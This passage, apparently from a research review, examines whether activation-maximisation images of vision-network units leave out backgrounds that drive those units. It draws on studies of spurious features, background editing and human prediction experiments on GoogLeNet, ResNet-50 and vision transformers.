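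Both versions rank pixels one at a time and remove a fixed percentage. One of the published settings removes the 90 per cent with the smallest contributions. In the illustrative unit, these are exactly the 900 background pixels, which each contribute little but together supply 60 per cent of the activation in the photograph. The percentage also stays the same however much the removed pixels matter, so the method would remove just as many from a unit that responds to the entire scene.

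However, clipping cannot explain most of the blank areas in that paper. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of regularisers and chose four. The one they preferred for most of their images used blur and a very small amount of decay, but no clipping.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune developed centre-biased regularisation to reduce the number of repeated fragments. They had noticed that heavy smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the middle of the image, and their method sharpens that object while discouraging new ones. It has five phases:

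- In the first three, of 150 steps each, the smoothing weakens and the steps get smaller. The canvas grows from 227 to 327 pixels across, and the window that the network sees stays near its centre.
- In the fourth, of 30 steps, the program keeps only the central 127 by 127 pixels of the gradient and works only on the middle of the image.
- In the fifth, of 10 steps, the window may move anywhere, which evens out the sharpness.

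In the fourth phase, about 69 per cent of the network's input receives no update, however strongly it might affect the unit. The method did reduce the repetition, producing a single can for the category "milk can", but, as Nguyen and colleagues note, the can had no relevant setting. One would expect this from a method that limits updates outside the centre, so a viewer can learn little about the milk-can unit from the bare surroundings.

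Addepalli and colleagues also set each pixel's learning rate from the gradients it has received so far, which widens any initial difference in how fast pixels develop. If the learning rate is proportional to the weight in the illustrative unit, the object's contrast grows 36 times as fast as the background's instead of 6 times. The program then finds the most active spot, starts again inside a small circle around it and gradually widens the circle, so the object has developed much further than its surroundings by the time the search reaches them.

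### Remedies that vary the image

Several methods try to show more of what activates a unit, so they might reveal a missing scene. Multifaceted visualisation, also from the 2016 paper, starts from averaged photographs instead of noise. For the "bell pepper" output, the program takes about 1,300 training photographs of peppers and describes each by its activations in a late layer of the network. It then sorts them by similarity into ten groups and averages the 15 most typical photographs in each group. Each blurry average starts a separate search.

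The results show more variety than a single optimised image can. They include a red pepper on a white background and green peppers on the plant. For "fishing reel", some reels appear on white, others on ocean blue or forest green. When Nguyen and colleagues started the milk-can search from an average of several photographs, which showed a blurry brown surface, they got a can on a table.

Backgrounds do reappear, then, but their colours and layout came from the photographs. If a unit ignores the area around a fishing reel, surroundings that started green will tend to stay green, so green surroundings are as ambiguous as grey ones.

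In some of the fishing-reel runs, the search began from a blend of two training photographs, one of which showed a fish on grass, and it added more fish instead of reels. This suggests that fish raise the reel output and that the search produces them when it starts close enough to an image containing fish. A search that starts from noise may end with a close-up of a reel, which would not reveal the effect of fish.

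The starting image did not always have this influence. Searches that began from blends of two kinds of photograph usually ended with one kind or the other, for example large ostrich heads against a blue sky or distant ostriches on a plain. Searches that began from stuffed or sliced peppers ended with whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues give three possible reasons for the missing stuffing:

- Whole and stuffed peppers may share so many details that the start had too little influence.
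- The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers.
- Whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search is drawn to them from a wide range of starting images.

The missing stuffing shows that the unit doesn't respond to stuffing only if the network never learned the association. People who hold this view also accept that the unit may respond to stuffing, but only weakly.

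The diversity terms of *Feature Visualization*, which reward images for differing from one another, can reveal a second cause of a unit's activation. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, they produced images of cars as well as cats and foxes. They are less suited to restoring a background, because each image must still activate the unit strongly and some differences lower activation more than others. In the illustrative channel where object patches score 3 and background patches score 1, turning every face to the left doesn't lower the average if left-facing faces also score 3. Replacing a tenth of the faces with grass lowers it from 3 to 2.8. The search will therefore vary the faces and leave the grass out unless the reward for being different is large, and a large reward makes unrelated details more likely.

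The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists further ways to vary the image, such as switching off some of the network's pathways, adding noise at every step, or activating two units at once. It describes their success as limited and notes that somebody has to decide how different the images should be. None of these methods rewards an image for containing the mixture of object and surroundings that the unit receives in photographs. Cars could appear for unit 55 because an image of cars activates it strongly even without cats. A lawn that only adds to the response to a dog's face cannot replace the face, even if it supplies much of the activation in photographs of dogs.

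## Evidence that units respond to backgrounds

A missing background misleads a viewer only if the background affects the unit's activation. Calculations on invented units cannot show whether real units respond to backgrounds.

Some units clearly respond to backgrounds. Most of the evidence concerns either neurons that detect grass, sand or water, or class outputs, which are named after objects but also increase when an object's usual surroundings are present. There is much less evidence about the case that matters most for the dispute, a neuron inside the network that appears to detect dog faces but also responds to grass.

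### Grass behind varied objects

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took the nine photographs that activated a channel most strongly and traced each activation back to the pixels. Their procedure keeps one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero and reverses the network's operations layer by layer. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small region, the procedure puts that value back in its original position. It also sets negative values to zero and applies each filter flipped horizontally and vertically. The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

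For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it.

The projections are a form of attribution. They follow the network's weights, which makes them better evidence than the presence of grass in nine photographs, but nobody changed the grass to see whether the activation fell. Zeiler and Fergus did run a similar test, in which they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded a channel's total activity at each position. In the three photographs they show, activity dropped strongly when the square covered the structure in the projection. They reasonably took this as support for their other projections too, but the grass channel was not among the three examples.

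The same photographs show that evidence about a class output cannot replace evidence about a channel, because the two can depend on different parts of an image. In a picture of a car, the most active channel responded to the text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In another picture, the most active channel responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on a dog.

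Zeiler and Fergus concluded from these examples that the network finds the object and does not just use its context. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, for example, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", since a ball was also in view. Three photographs are too few to show this for a thousand classes, and later researchers found many classes for which context matters a lot.

### Arms, leashes and sky in optimised images

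Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published optimised images that included context. In *Inceptionism*, they started from random noise and adjusted it towards one class at a time, constraining neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The four images they show for "dumbbell" contain dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

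That explanation is a guess. They report neither a check of the training photographs nor how the dumbbell score changed when they removed the arm. Still, a preference for correlated neighbours doesn't specifically favour arms, so arm-like patterns most likely raised the score. If so, activation maximisation revealed that the class output responded to the arm.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has similar cases from GoogLeNet. One unit in layer 4b responds to trees in front of sky and ground, and according to the appendix, images for this layer begin to contain more context. A unit in layer 4c responds to dogs on leashes. Optimised images therefore don't always leave out surroundings.

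These examples are not a fair sample of backgrounds, though. An arm grips the dumbbell and a leash is attached to the dog, so the context forms one compact pattern with the object. A lawn surrounds a dog and looks much the same whether or not the dog is there. People also noticed these examples because the context was visible. A unit whose image omitted an equally important context would have looked like an ordinary object detector.

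### How many neurons respond to surroundings

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, tried to find such neurons systematically. They used a robust ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose training included images with small, deliberately misleading changes. Optimised images for robust networks tend to be more recognisable. They studied the 2,048 neurons in the network's penultimate layer, which feed directly into the class outputs. The logit for class k is

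f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

where φ_j(x) is the activation of neuron j, w_kj is its weight for the class and b_k is a constant. If sand raises a neuron that has a positive weight for "fiddler crab", then sand also raises the fiddler-crab logit through that neuron.

For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi averaged each neuron's activation over the photographs that the network assigned to the class, multiplied that average by the neuron's weight for the class, and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Five paid workers then judged each of the 1,160 pairs of class and neuron. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs that an optimiser had altered to increase its activation. They decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background.

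A majority chose one of the last two answers for 160 pairs, or 14 per cent. Singla and Feizi call these features spurious, meaning they tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. There was at least one spurious feature in 93 of the 232 classes, and all five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

The 160 pairs are not a count of background neurons, because some involve separate objects, such as the fingers in photographs of plasters, and some neurons appear more than once. A neuron can matter to several classes. Neuron 925, for instance, is among the spurious features for black swans, red-breasted mergansers and hippopotamuses. The 232 classes were mostly ones on which networks did especially well or badly, so the 14 per cent may not hold for the rest of ImageNet.

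The workers also based their labels mainly on location. Their written reasons mention the highlighted regions of the heatmaps more than 1,200 times and the optimised versions only 29 times. A heatmap that peaks over water is good evidence that the water matters, but the unit could be responding to something nearby, as with the feature that seemed to detect open mouths.

In some cases, the optimised version of an image showed which feature a neuron responded to when the heatmap did not. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but when the optimiser increased the neuron's activation, it amplified the wires.

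Singla and Feizi then tested whether the highlighted regions mattered to an ordinary ResNet-50, which had not had the robust training. For each feature, they took the 65 photographs of the class that activated the neuron most and added random noise:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise, and m is the heatmap rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the noise is strongest where the neuron was most active. At σ = 0.25, people can still easily see what the photograph shows.

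For "drake", the male duck, accuracy was 95.4 per cent on clean photographs. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object did.

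This experiment alters the image, so it is evidence of what drives the class output of a second network. Singla and Feizi did not measure how the noise changed the activation of the neuron that had supplied the heatmap. The effect also varied a great deal by class, even for one neuron. Noise on the region of neuron 925 caused drops of about 3 points for mergansers, 5 for black swans and 28 for hippopotamuses. Part of any drop may come from what the noise adds to the image, and the heatmaps can overlap the object. Singla and Feizi used noise rather than black patches because networks rarely see black patches in training, which would have made a drop even harder to interpret.

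### Surroundings without the object

A cleaner test of a class output is to show the network the surroundings alone. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this with real photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They first searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features, again with a robust ResNet-50, but studied combinations of neurons instead of single neurons.

For each training photograph of a class, they listed how much every penultimate neuron contributed to the class logit. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, then split these contributions into components. The logit becomes

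f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds to or subtracts from the logit for image x. Each component is a learned feature direction in its own right, and tends to pick out a subgroup of the photographs. For "hummingbird", one component picked out photographs with a bird feeder, which was visible in about 15 per cent of the training photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues also made an optimised image for each component they considered. They started from uniform grey and looked for the change δ that raised α_l most, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 30. If the image has 224 by 224 pixels and the change is spread evenly, this limit allows each colour value to move by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The optimised image for the feeder component showed a feeder and no hummingbird. Activation maximisation with a tight limit on contrast can therefore produce surroundings, at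 least when it maximises a component that responds mainly to them.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the feeder alone was enough for a network to predict "hummingbird". They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by α_l and looked for ones that contained the feature without the object. Four networks all classified photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti without trains as "freight car", and plants without koalas as "koala". Two of the feeder photographs showed bees, and the networks still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

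They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and tested many networks on them. The score is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a random test photograph of the class than to a random photograph with only the spurious feature, averaged over the classes. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1, and one that could not tell the two groups apart would score 0.5.

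| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet first, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet first, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 |

The photograph without the object scored higher in about 37 per cent of comparisons for the robust ResNet-50, and in about 15 per cent for the ViT-B trained only on the smaller ImageNet. Vision transformers, for which *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) adapts earlier techniques for class images, can therefore respond to backgrounds too.

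Every photograph in the set had already led at least two of four networks to predict the absent class. The scores therefore do not measure how often surroundings cause a network to misclassify an image in ordinary use. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, so some of its disadvantage may come from this selection.

The photographs show that something other than the object is enough to produce the class, which is stronger evidence than co-occurrence alone. It is less clear what that something is, because a photograph of a feeder usually contains flowers or foliage too, and no one compared the same scene with and without the feeder.

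Neuhaus and colleagues replaced positive values of α_l with zero for every component they had labelled spurious, so that these components could no longer raise the logit. The robust ResNet-50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ordinary test accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Some rise was to be expected, because they had picked the photographs for their high values of α_l. But the rise confirms that these components produce part of the response to surroundings. The score is still below 1, which suggests that other parts of the network produce the rest.

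### Changing the background and keeping the object

Testing what a background adds when the object is present requires changing the background around the same object, so photographs without the object are not enough. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) made such changes with a generative model in *DiG-IN*, testing neurons that Singla and Feizi's workers had labelled spurious.

The generative model is Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, guided by a text description. With a suitable sampling method, the picture depends only on the initial noise and the numbers that encode the text. A program can therefore compute how a small change in either of these inputs would affect a neuron in a classifier that receives the picture. The search adjusts these inputs instead of the pixels, which keeps the results close to realistic photographs.

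To change the background of a particular photograph, the method works as follows:

1. It finds initial noise and text inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph almost exactly.
2. A segmentation model marks the object. The resulting mask S is about 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
3. The search adjusts the generator's inputs to raise the neuron's activation, with a penalty for changes to the object.
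4. A second search starts from the same photograph and lowers the activation, with the same penalty.

When the activation is to rise, the search maximises

φ_n(x) − a‖S ⊙ (z − z₀)‖² − b‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

where φ_n is the neuron's activation, x₀ is the original photograph and x the new picture. z₀ and z are the compressed versions of the two that Stable Diffusion uses internally, and a and b set the strength of the penalties. The mask removes the background from both penalties, so the background can change freely.

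Raising the fiddler-crab neuron's activation enhanced the sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab changed very little. Augustin and colleagues report that the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically with the neuron's activation. The same procedure added or removed dry grass for a neuron linked to prairie chickens.

A weakness of this design is that the search can change little except the background, so it will find some background that raises the activation of almost any neuron sensitive to that area. The informative part is which background it finds. The search was not set up to draw sand, and the result is unlikely to be an accident, because the opposite search removed the sand. But a realistic new beach can also differ from the old one in colour and lighting, so the pictures do not completely isolate the effect of the sand.

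The result is evidence against two of the four readings of a blank area. If this class output did not respond to sand, or if sand were redundant once a crab was visible, changing the sand around an intact crab should have made little difference to the confidence. However, confidence is a softmax probability, so the new background may have changed it partly by affecting the outputs for other classes.

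Augustin and colleagues also tested images without the named animal. They started from photographs of a fireboat and an American alligator and maximised a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to great white sharks. This changed the surface of the water, which was enough to change the classifier's prediction to "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

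They then compared four neurons labelled spurious with four labelled core, which the workers had judged to respond to the object. An attribution method scored how much each region of the new pictures contributed to the neuron's activation. The table gives the share of the total score that lay outside the object.

| Class | Neuron | Earlier label | Share outside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 870 | Spurious | 0.86 |
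| American alligator | 341 | Spurious | 0.83 |
| Prairie chicken | 565 | Spurious | 0.82 |
| Great white shark | 1697 | Spurious | 0.77 |
| Fiddler crab | 952 | Core | 0.50 |
| Prairie chicken | 1297 | Core | 0.44 |
| Koala | 1571 | Core | 0.33 |
| Leonberg (a dog breed) | 1065 | Core | 0.31 |

The two groups do not overlap, which supports the workers' labels. The core neurons matter more to the dispute, because a viewer would take them for object detectors, yet between 31 and 50 per cent of the attribution lies outside the object. But the design inflates these shares. Augustin and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps the object fixed, so the search favours background changes that activate the neuron, even when it is a core neuron. The shares could be much lower in ordinary photographs. A version that left the photographs unchanged would have been a better test of whether object detectors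 also respond to surroundings.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that "background" is too broad a category for such tests. In a different convolutional network, Augustin and colleagues found four neurons that each responded strongly to a different kind of water, but not to the pictures made for the other three. If a neuron's activation fell when a calm lake was replaced with rough sea, the neuron might depend on calm water rather than on water in general. If the activation did not change, other backgrounds might still affect it.

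They also compared their pictures with Singla and Feizi's optimised versions, which come from changing pixels directly. The direct method reached higher activations but produced mostly artificial patterns, and it usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. A viewer could easily fail to recognise sand or dry grass in such a picture, even though the picture activates the neuron more strongly than real sand does. The search has filled the area with something, but this can hide the role of the background just as well as an omission would.

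### Training a network without backgrounds

If class outputs respond to surroundings because the training photographs included them, then removing the surroundings from those photographs should change both the network and its optimised images. Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*. They trained four copies of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on PASCAL VOC 2012, an image collection with 20 classes and hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

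Nielsen and colleagues trained the first copy on ordinary photographs. For the second, they made the background black by setting every pixel outside the object to zero, and for the third they replaced the background with random noise. They trained the fourth on a mixture, half with black backgrounds and half unchanged. Each copy trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with the same settings. They then maximised class outputs with a simple penalty on the size of the pixel values.

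| Training images | Validation accuracy | Appearance of the optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.81% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black background | 83.55% | Ears and eyes for "cat", an orange pot and green leaves for "potted plant" |
| Noise background | 78.95% | Sharper edges, but no recognisable cats and only noise for "TV monitor" |
| Mixed | 88.84% | Cats and plants with extra details around them |

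The mixed network's images of cats included surrounding details that, according to Nielsen and colleagues, might be what the cats were sitting on, and its potted plants stood on part of a table or platform. The images from the network trained on black backgrounds had neither. Its training images never showed a table behind a plant, so it could not learn to associate the two.

This fits the view that activation maximisation shows surroundings when a class output has learned to use them. But Nielsen and colleagues did not remove the table from a photograph and measure the mixed network's response, so the table's influence on the output is only inferred from the generated image. They also compared just one network per training set and judged the images by eye, for four of the 20 classes. They say their conclusions should be checked with quantitative measures.

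The ordinary network makes the result harder to interpret. It had the most chance to learn from surroundings, but its images show no recognisable surroundings or objects. Noise probably dominated the search because the regulariser was so weak, and blank or noisy areas in those images don't show what the network learned about tables. The black backgrounds may have made the objects easier to draw for a reason unrelated to context, since an object cut out against black has an unusually clear outline.

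Validation accuracy was 11.3 points lower when the training photographs had black backgrounds and 15.9 points lower when they had noise, but this doesn't prove that backgrounds help. All four networks were tested on ordinary photographs. Those trained with black or noise backgrounds had no natural backgrounds in their training data, so unfamiliar clutter may have caused extra errors even if the network trained on ordinary photographs made little use of context. Testing every network on every kind of background would have been a fairer comparison.

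Nielsen and colleagues conclude that their training methods improved accuracy and that the mixed set did best, but this is true only on the training images, where the mixed network reached 99.95 per cent and the ordinary one 99.49. On the validation photographs, the ordinary network was 6 percentage points more accurate than the mixed one.

### The missing count

None of these experiments shows how many units have optimised images that omit a background that activates them. Singla and Feizi started the optimisation from photographs, which already contained the background. Neuhaus and colleagues started from grey, which could reveal an omission, but they labelled a component spurious only if its optimised image mainly showed something other than the class object. A component that responded to both a bird and its branch, but whose image showed only the bird, would not have been labelled spurious.

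Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in 233 classes, and they report that Singla and Feizi's approach, which did not require the feature to appear in an optimised image, found 630 in 357 classes. The 308 extra features should not be treated as omissions, because the two searches used different networks, examined different numbers of candidates per class and split the network's response in different ways. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their own components to Singla and Feizi's network and relaxed their criteria, they found more spurious features than Singla and Feizi had.

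The studies also date from 2021 to 2023, and both totals come from robust versions of ResNet-50, so even a reliable count of omissions from this material would apply to only one older kind of network. A reliable count would require choosing units without looking at their optimised images, changing the backgrounds of photographs to find out which units respond, and only then checking how many of the optimised images leave those backgrounds out.

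## Whether optimised images predict responses to ordinary photographs

Researchers can test whether people draw correct conclusions from optimised images even without knowing how often those images omit the background. Suppose a dog-face unit also responds to grass, but its optimised image shows only faces. Someone who has studied that image will probably wrongly expect the unit to respond just as strongly when the grass in a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues came closest to testing this in 2021, when they asked people to predict how hiding part of a photograph would change a unit's activation.

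### Predicting the effect of a hidden patch

The experiment used 18 randomly chosen channels of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. For each channel, the researchers took ImageNet photographs that activated it very strongly and made two copies of each. They hid a different part of the scene in each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the area it covered. A program tried every position for the square and chose the two that gave the lowest and highest activation. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

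The participants were 323 crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, and two experts, the study's first authors. Most crowdworkers also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly. Each of these crowdworkers saw only one kind of reference image, and the results for each kind come from 50 people.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
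| Nine dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Five dataset examples and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Dataset examples blurred outside one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for optimised images, but its results section and Zimmermann and colleagues' own online summary give 67. The crowdworkers' averages are uncertain by 3 or 4 points either way. Among the crowdworkers, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others.

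Optimised images helped people a little, but no more than photographs did. This is a problem for the causal view, because the task required people to separate the part of a scene that matters from its surroundings.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The crowdworkers who saw reference images had to get every answer right in a block of practice trials before they could start. Those with optimised images took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with 4 seconds for those without references. The experts did only slightly better, even though they had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times.

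People who saw the same kind of optimised images often disagreed about which region mattered. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.14 among people who had seen optimised images and 0.33 among those who had seen dataset examples. Optimised images may therefore be harder to interpret consistently than dataset examples, even when a crisp pattern makes the answer look obvious.

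### How far the main object gets you

Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well someone could do by ignoring the reference images and following a simple rule. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible scored 63 per cent, as did choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied region, such as a plain sky. Choosing the copy in which the square hid the less eye-catching region, according to a model of where people look, scored 61 per cent.

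The object rule is the most directly relevant to backgrounds. Three of the researchers judged which square hid more of the main object in each of the 180 pairs of copies. They could not decide on 58 pairs, often because the photograph had no clear main object, and a random choice replaced their judgement.

They did not report the rule's accuracy on the other 122 pairs, but the published figures allow an estimate. An accuracy of 63 per cent means about 113 correct answers out of 180. About 29 of these would come from the 58 random choices, which leaves 84 out of 122, or 69 per cent. So in roughly three in ten of these pairs, the square that hid less of the object lowered the activation more.

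However, the appendix by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that this estimate is too high. The 63 per cent is the average of the three researchers' separate scores, but the 58 random choices come from a version that uses their majority vote. That version scored 70 per cent. With that score, the same arithmetic gives about 97 correct answers out of 122, or 80 per cent, so the share of exceptions falls to two in ten.

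With two exceptions in ten, a viewer can't assume that the main object always matters most. But the background didn't drive the unit in every exception. If a channel responds to snouts, covering the snout can matter more than covering a larger part of the dog's body. The two squares could also overlap, and some judgements about which one hid more of the object may have been wrong.

The rule about varied regions failed in 37 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, covering the less varied region with the square lowered the activation more. Some of these regions may have been walls or skies, which an optimised image could easily leave out, but many pairs may have differed very little in contrast.

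There is no figure for the participants' accuracy on the pairs that broke the object rule. If optimised images reveal backgrounds that matter, people who had seen them should have done better on those pairs than people who had seen nothing. If the images hide such backgrounds, people who had seen them might even have done worse. The overall accuracy of 67 per cent is compatible with both. Zimmermann and colleagues could not compare the object rule with people's answers pair by pair because so many of the rule's answers were random.

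There is some indirect evidence that people favour conspicuous objects, which would usually lead them to overlook a background such as a lawn. Of the rules that Zimmermann and colleagues compared with participants' choices, the one about eye-catching regions agreed best. The kappa values were 0.27 for people shown optimised images, 0.40 for those shown dataset examples and 0.32 for those with no references.

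Zimmermann and colleagues point out that squares of a fixed size and shape can't precisely cover the region that matters most, and recommend testing more units and other networks. The size of the square is a serious limitation for backgrounds, because a square that covers about 16 per cent of the photograph can hide many faces completely but only a small part of a large lawn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawn fills 64 per cent of a photograph and adds 6 to the activation, spread evenly over its area. A dog's face adds 4 and fits under the square. The square can hide at most a quarter of the lawn, which lowers the activation by 1.5, while hiding the face lowers it by 4. In this experiment, the face would then count as the region that matters, even though the lawn adds more to the activation.

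*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a later experiment that used the same task with several kinds of optimised image. In it, 174 participants judged units in the output layer, and a control group saw no optimised images. How often people chose correctly depended on both the kind of optimised image and the network. The small benefit that Zimmermann and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on their choice of method and network. Output units are also an easier case than channels inside a network, because each has a known category.

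### Choosing between whole photographs

The occlusion experiment developed from an easier one. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two different photographs, one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strong one. As references, participants saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all optimised or all photographs.

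Ten people took part in the first laboratory experiment. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images as references and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they did little better than guessing.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with accuracy of 72 per cent for optimised images and 91 per cent for photographs. Some participants had worked with neural networks, but they did no better than the others. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, the format many publications use for optimised images, accuracy was 64 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the full comparison online with 130 people per condition and got 65 per cent with optimised images and 84 per cent with photographs.

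The task does not require participants to separate an object from its surroundings, so this result does not settle the matter in favour of photographs. A misleading correlation can help participants as much as a real cause. If the reference photographs all show dogs on grass, a participant can pick a new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the dog or the grass activates the unit.

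In the occlusion task, the surroundings can't help crowdworkers in this way because both copies come from the same photograph. Crowdworkers did equally well on that task with photographs and optimised images. Their better results with photographs in the easier task may therefore come partly from correlations, as defenders of optimised images would expect. This is still not evidence in favour of optimised images, because crowdworkers did no better with them than with photographs when the correlations couldn't help.

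### Newer and larger networks

Most of this evidence comes from GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks by giving more than 1,900 crowdworkers the choice between two photographs. The largest network had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

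Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time with dataset examples, and this varied little between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Optimised images were less helpful than dataset examples for every network where the researchers compared the two. They helped more for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but dataset examples were still much better for the robust network.

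For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by using photographs from the 99th percentile instead of those with the most extreme activations. The strongly activating photograph still ranked above 99 per cent of the collection, but accuracy with optimised images fell almost to the level of guessing. This matters for backgrounds because a scene that adds moderately to a unit's activation would show up mostly in photographs that are not at the extreme, where optimised images gave people almost no help.

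Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They ran a version that replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which should give participants almost no useful information. Accuracy should then have been 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, because people could still use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong photograph.

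This reverses the ranking of the two networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer, but according to Colin and colleagues, the transformer is 27 points above its own baseline and the ResNet-50 only 23. Some of the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues found with optimised images may also come from elimination, since their participants saw weakly activating references too.

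Colin and colleagues designed a different task in which people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to respond. They studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. Participants saw one optimised image, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The researchers scored the clicks using a heatmap that RISE produced for the new photograph. RISE is an attribution method that hides many random parts of an image and records the effect.

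The score depends on p, the share of pixels whose heatmap value is below the value at the clicked point, and on p_μ, the share whose value is below the heatmap's average. For a click on an above-average pixel, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

For example, if 70 per cent of pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 91 per cent of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

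The median score was 0.86 for a transformer trained to recognise labelled categories. It was between 0.71 and 0.80 for four general-purpose transformers of similar size, two trained on captioned images and two on images alone. Scores were higher for networks whose features responded to small, well-defined regions. Colin and colleagues suggest that general-purpose networks tend to develop features that respond over wide areas and mix local content with the surrounding scene. If they are right, missing backgrounds may matter more for these networks than for GoogLeNet.

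However, the clicks can't show whether optimised images omit a background. Every participant also saw photographs and heatmaps, so the contribution of the optimised image is unknown. A participant can also score highly with a single click without identifying everything the feature responds to. If a feature responds strongly to a dog's face and moderately to the lawn, someone who wrongly believes the lawn is irrelevant still gets a nearly perfect score by clicking on the face.

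In a separate task, people described each feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, although clicks for that network had the lowest median score. A viewer who feels sure what a feature detects may therefore still be wrong about where it responds. Görgün and colleagues also tested their optimised images on 58 people, who judged how well the images matched words or photographs but did not predict which regions matter.

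### What a maximum reveals about a function

People might predict responses badly because optimised images are hard to interpret, in which case clearer images would solve the problem. But even a clear image that maximises the activation might lack the information needed for the prediction. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues prove several theorems about this second possibility.

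In this analysis, a unit is a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activations themselves, f_max and f_min. The analysis assumes that the search for these images worked perfectly. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation for other images.

One rule is to always guess the value halfway between f_min and f_max. It never misses by more than half the range. The first theorem says that, for many kinds of function, no other rule guarantees anything better. For any unit and any rule, there is a second unit f′ of the same kind, with the same two images and the same two activations, such that for some image

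error ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

A second theorem shows that, for most kinds of function, the viewer cannot reliably answer even the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict the activation, at least roughly | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
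| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its activation changes with the image at no more than a known rate | No | Only if that rate is small |
| It is linear and has several inputs | No | No |
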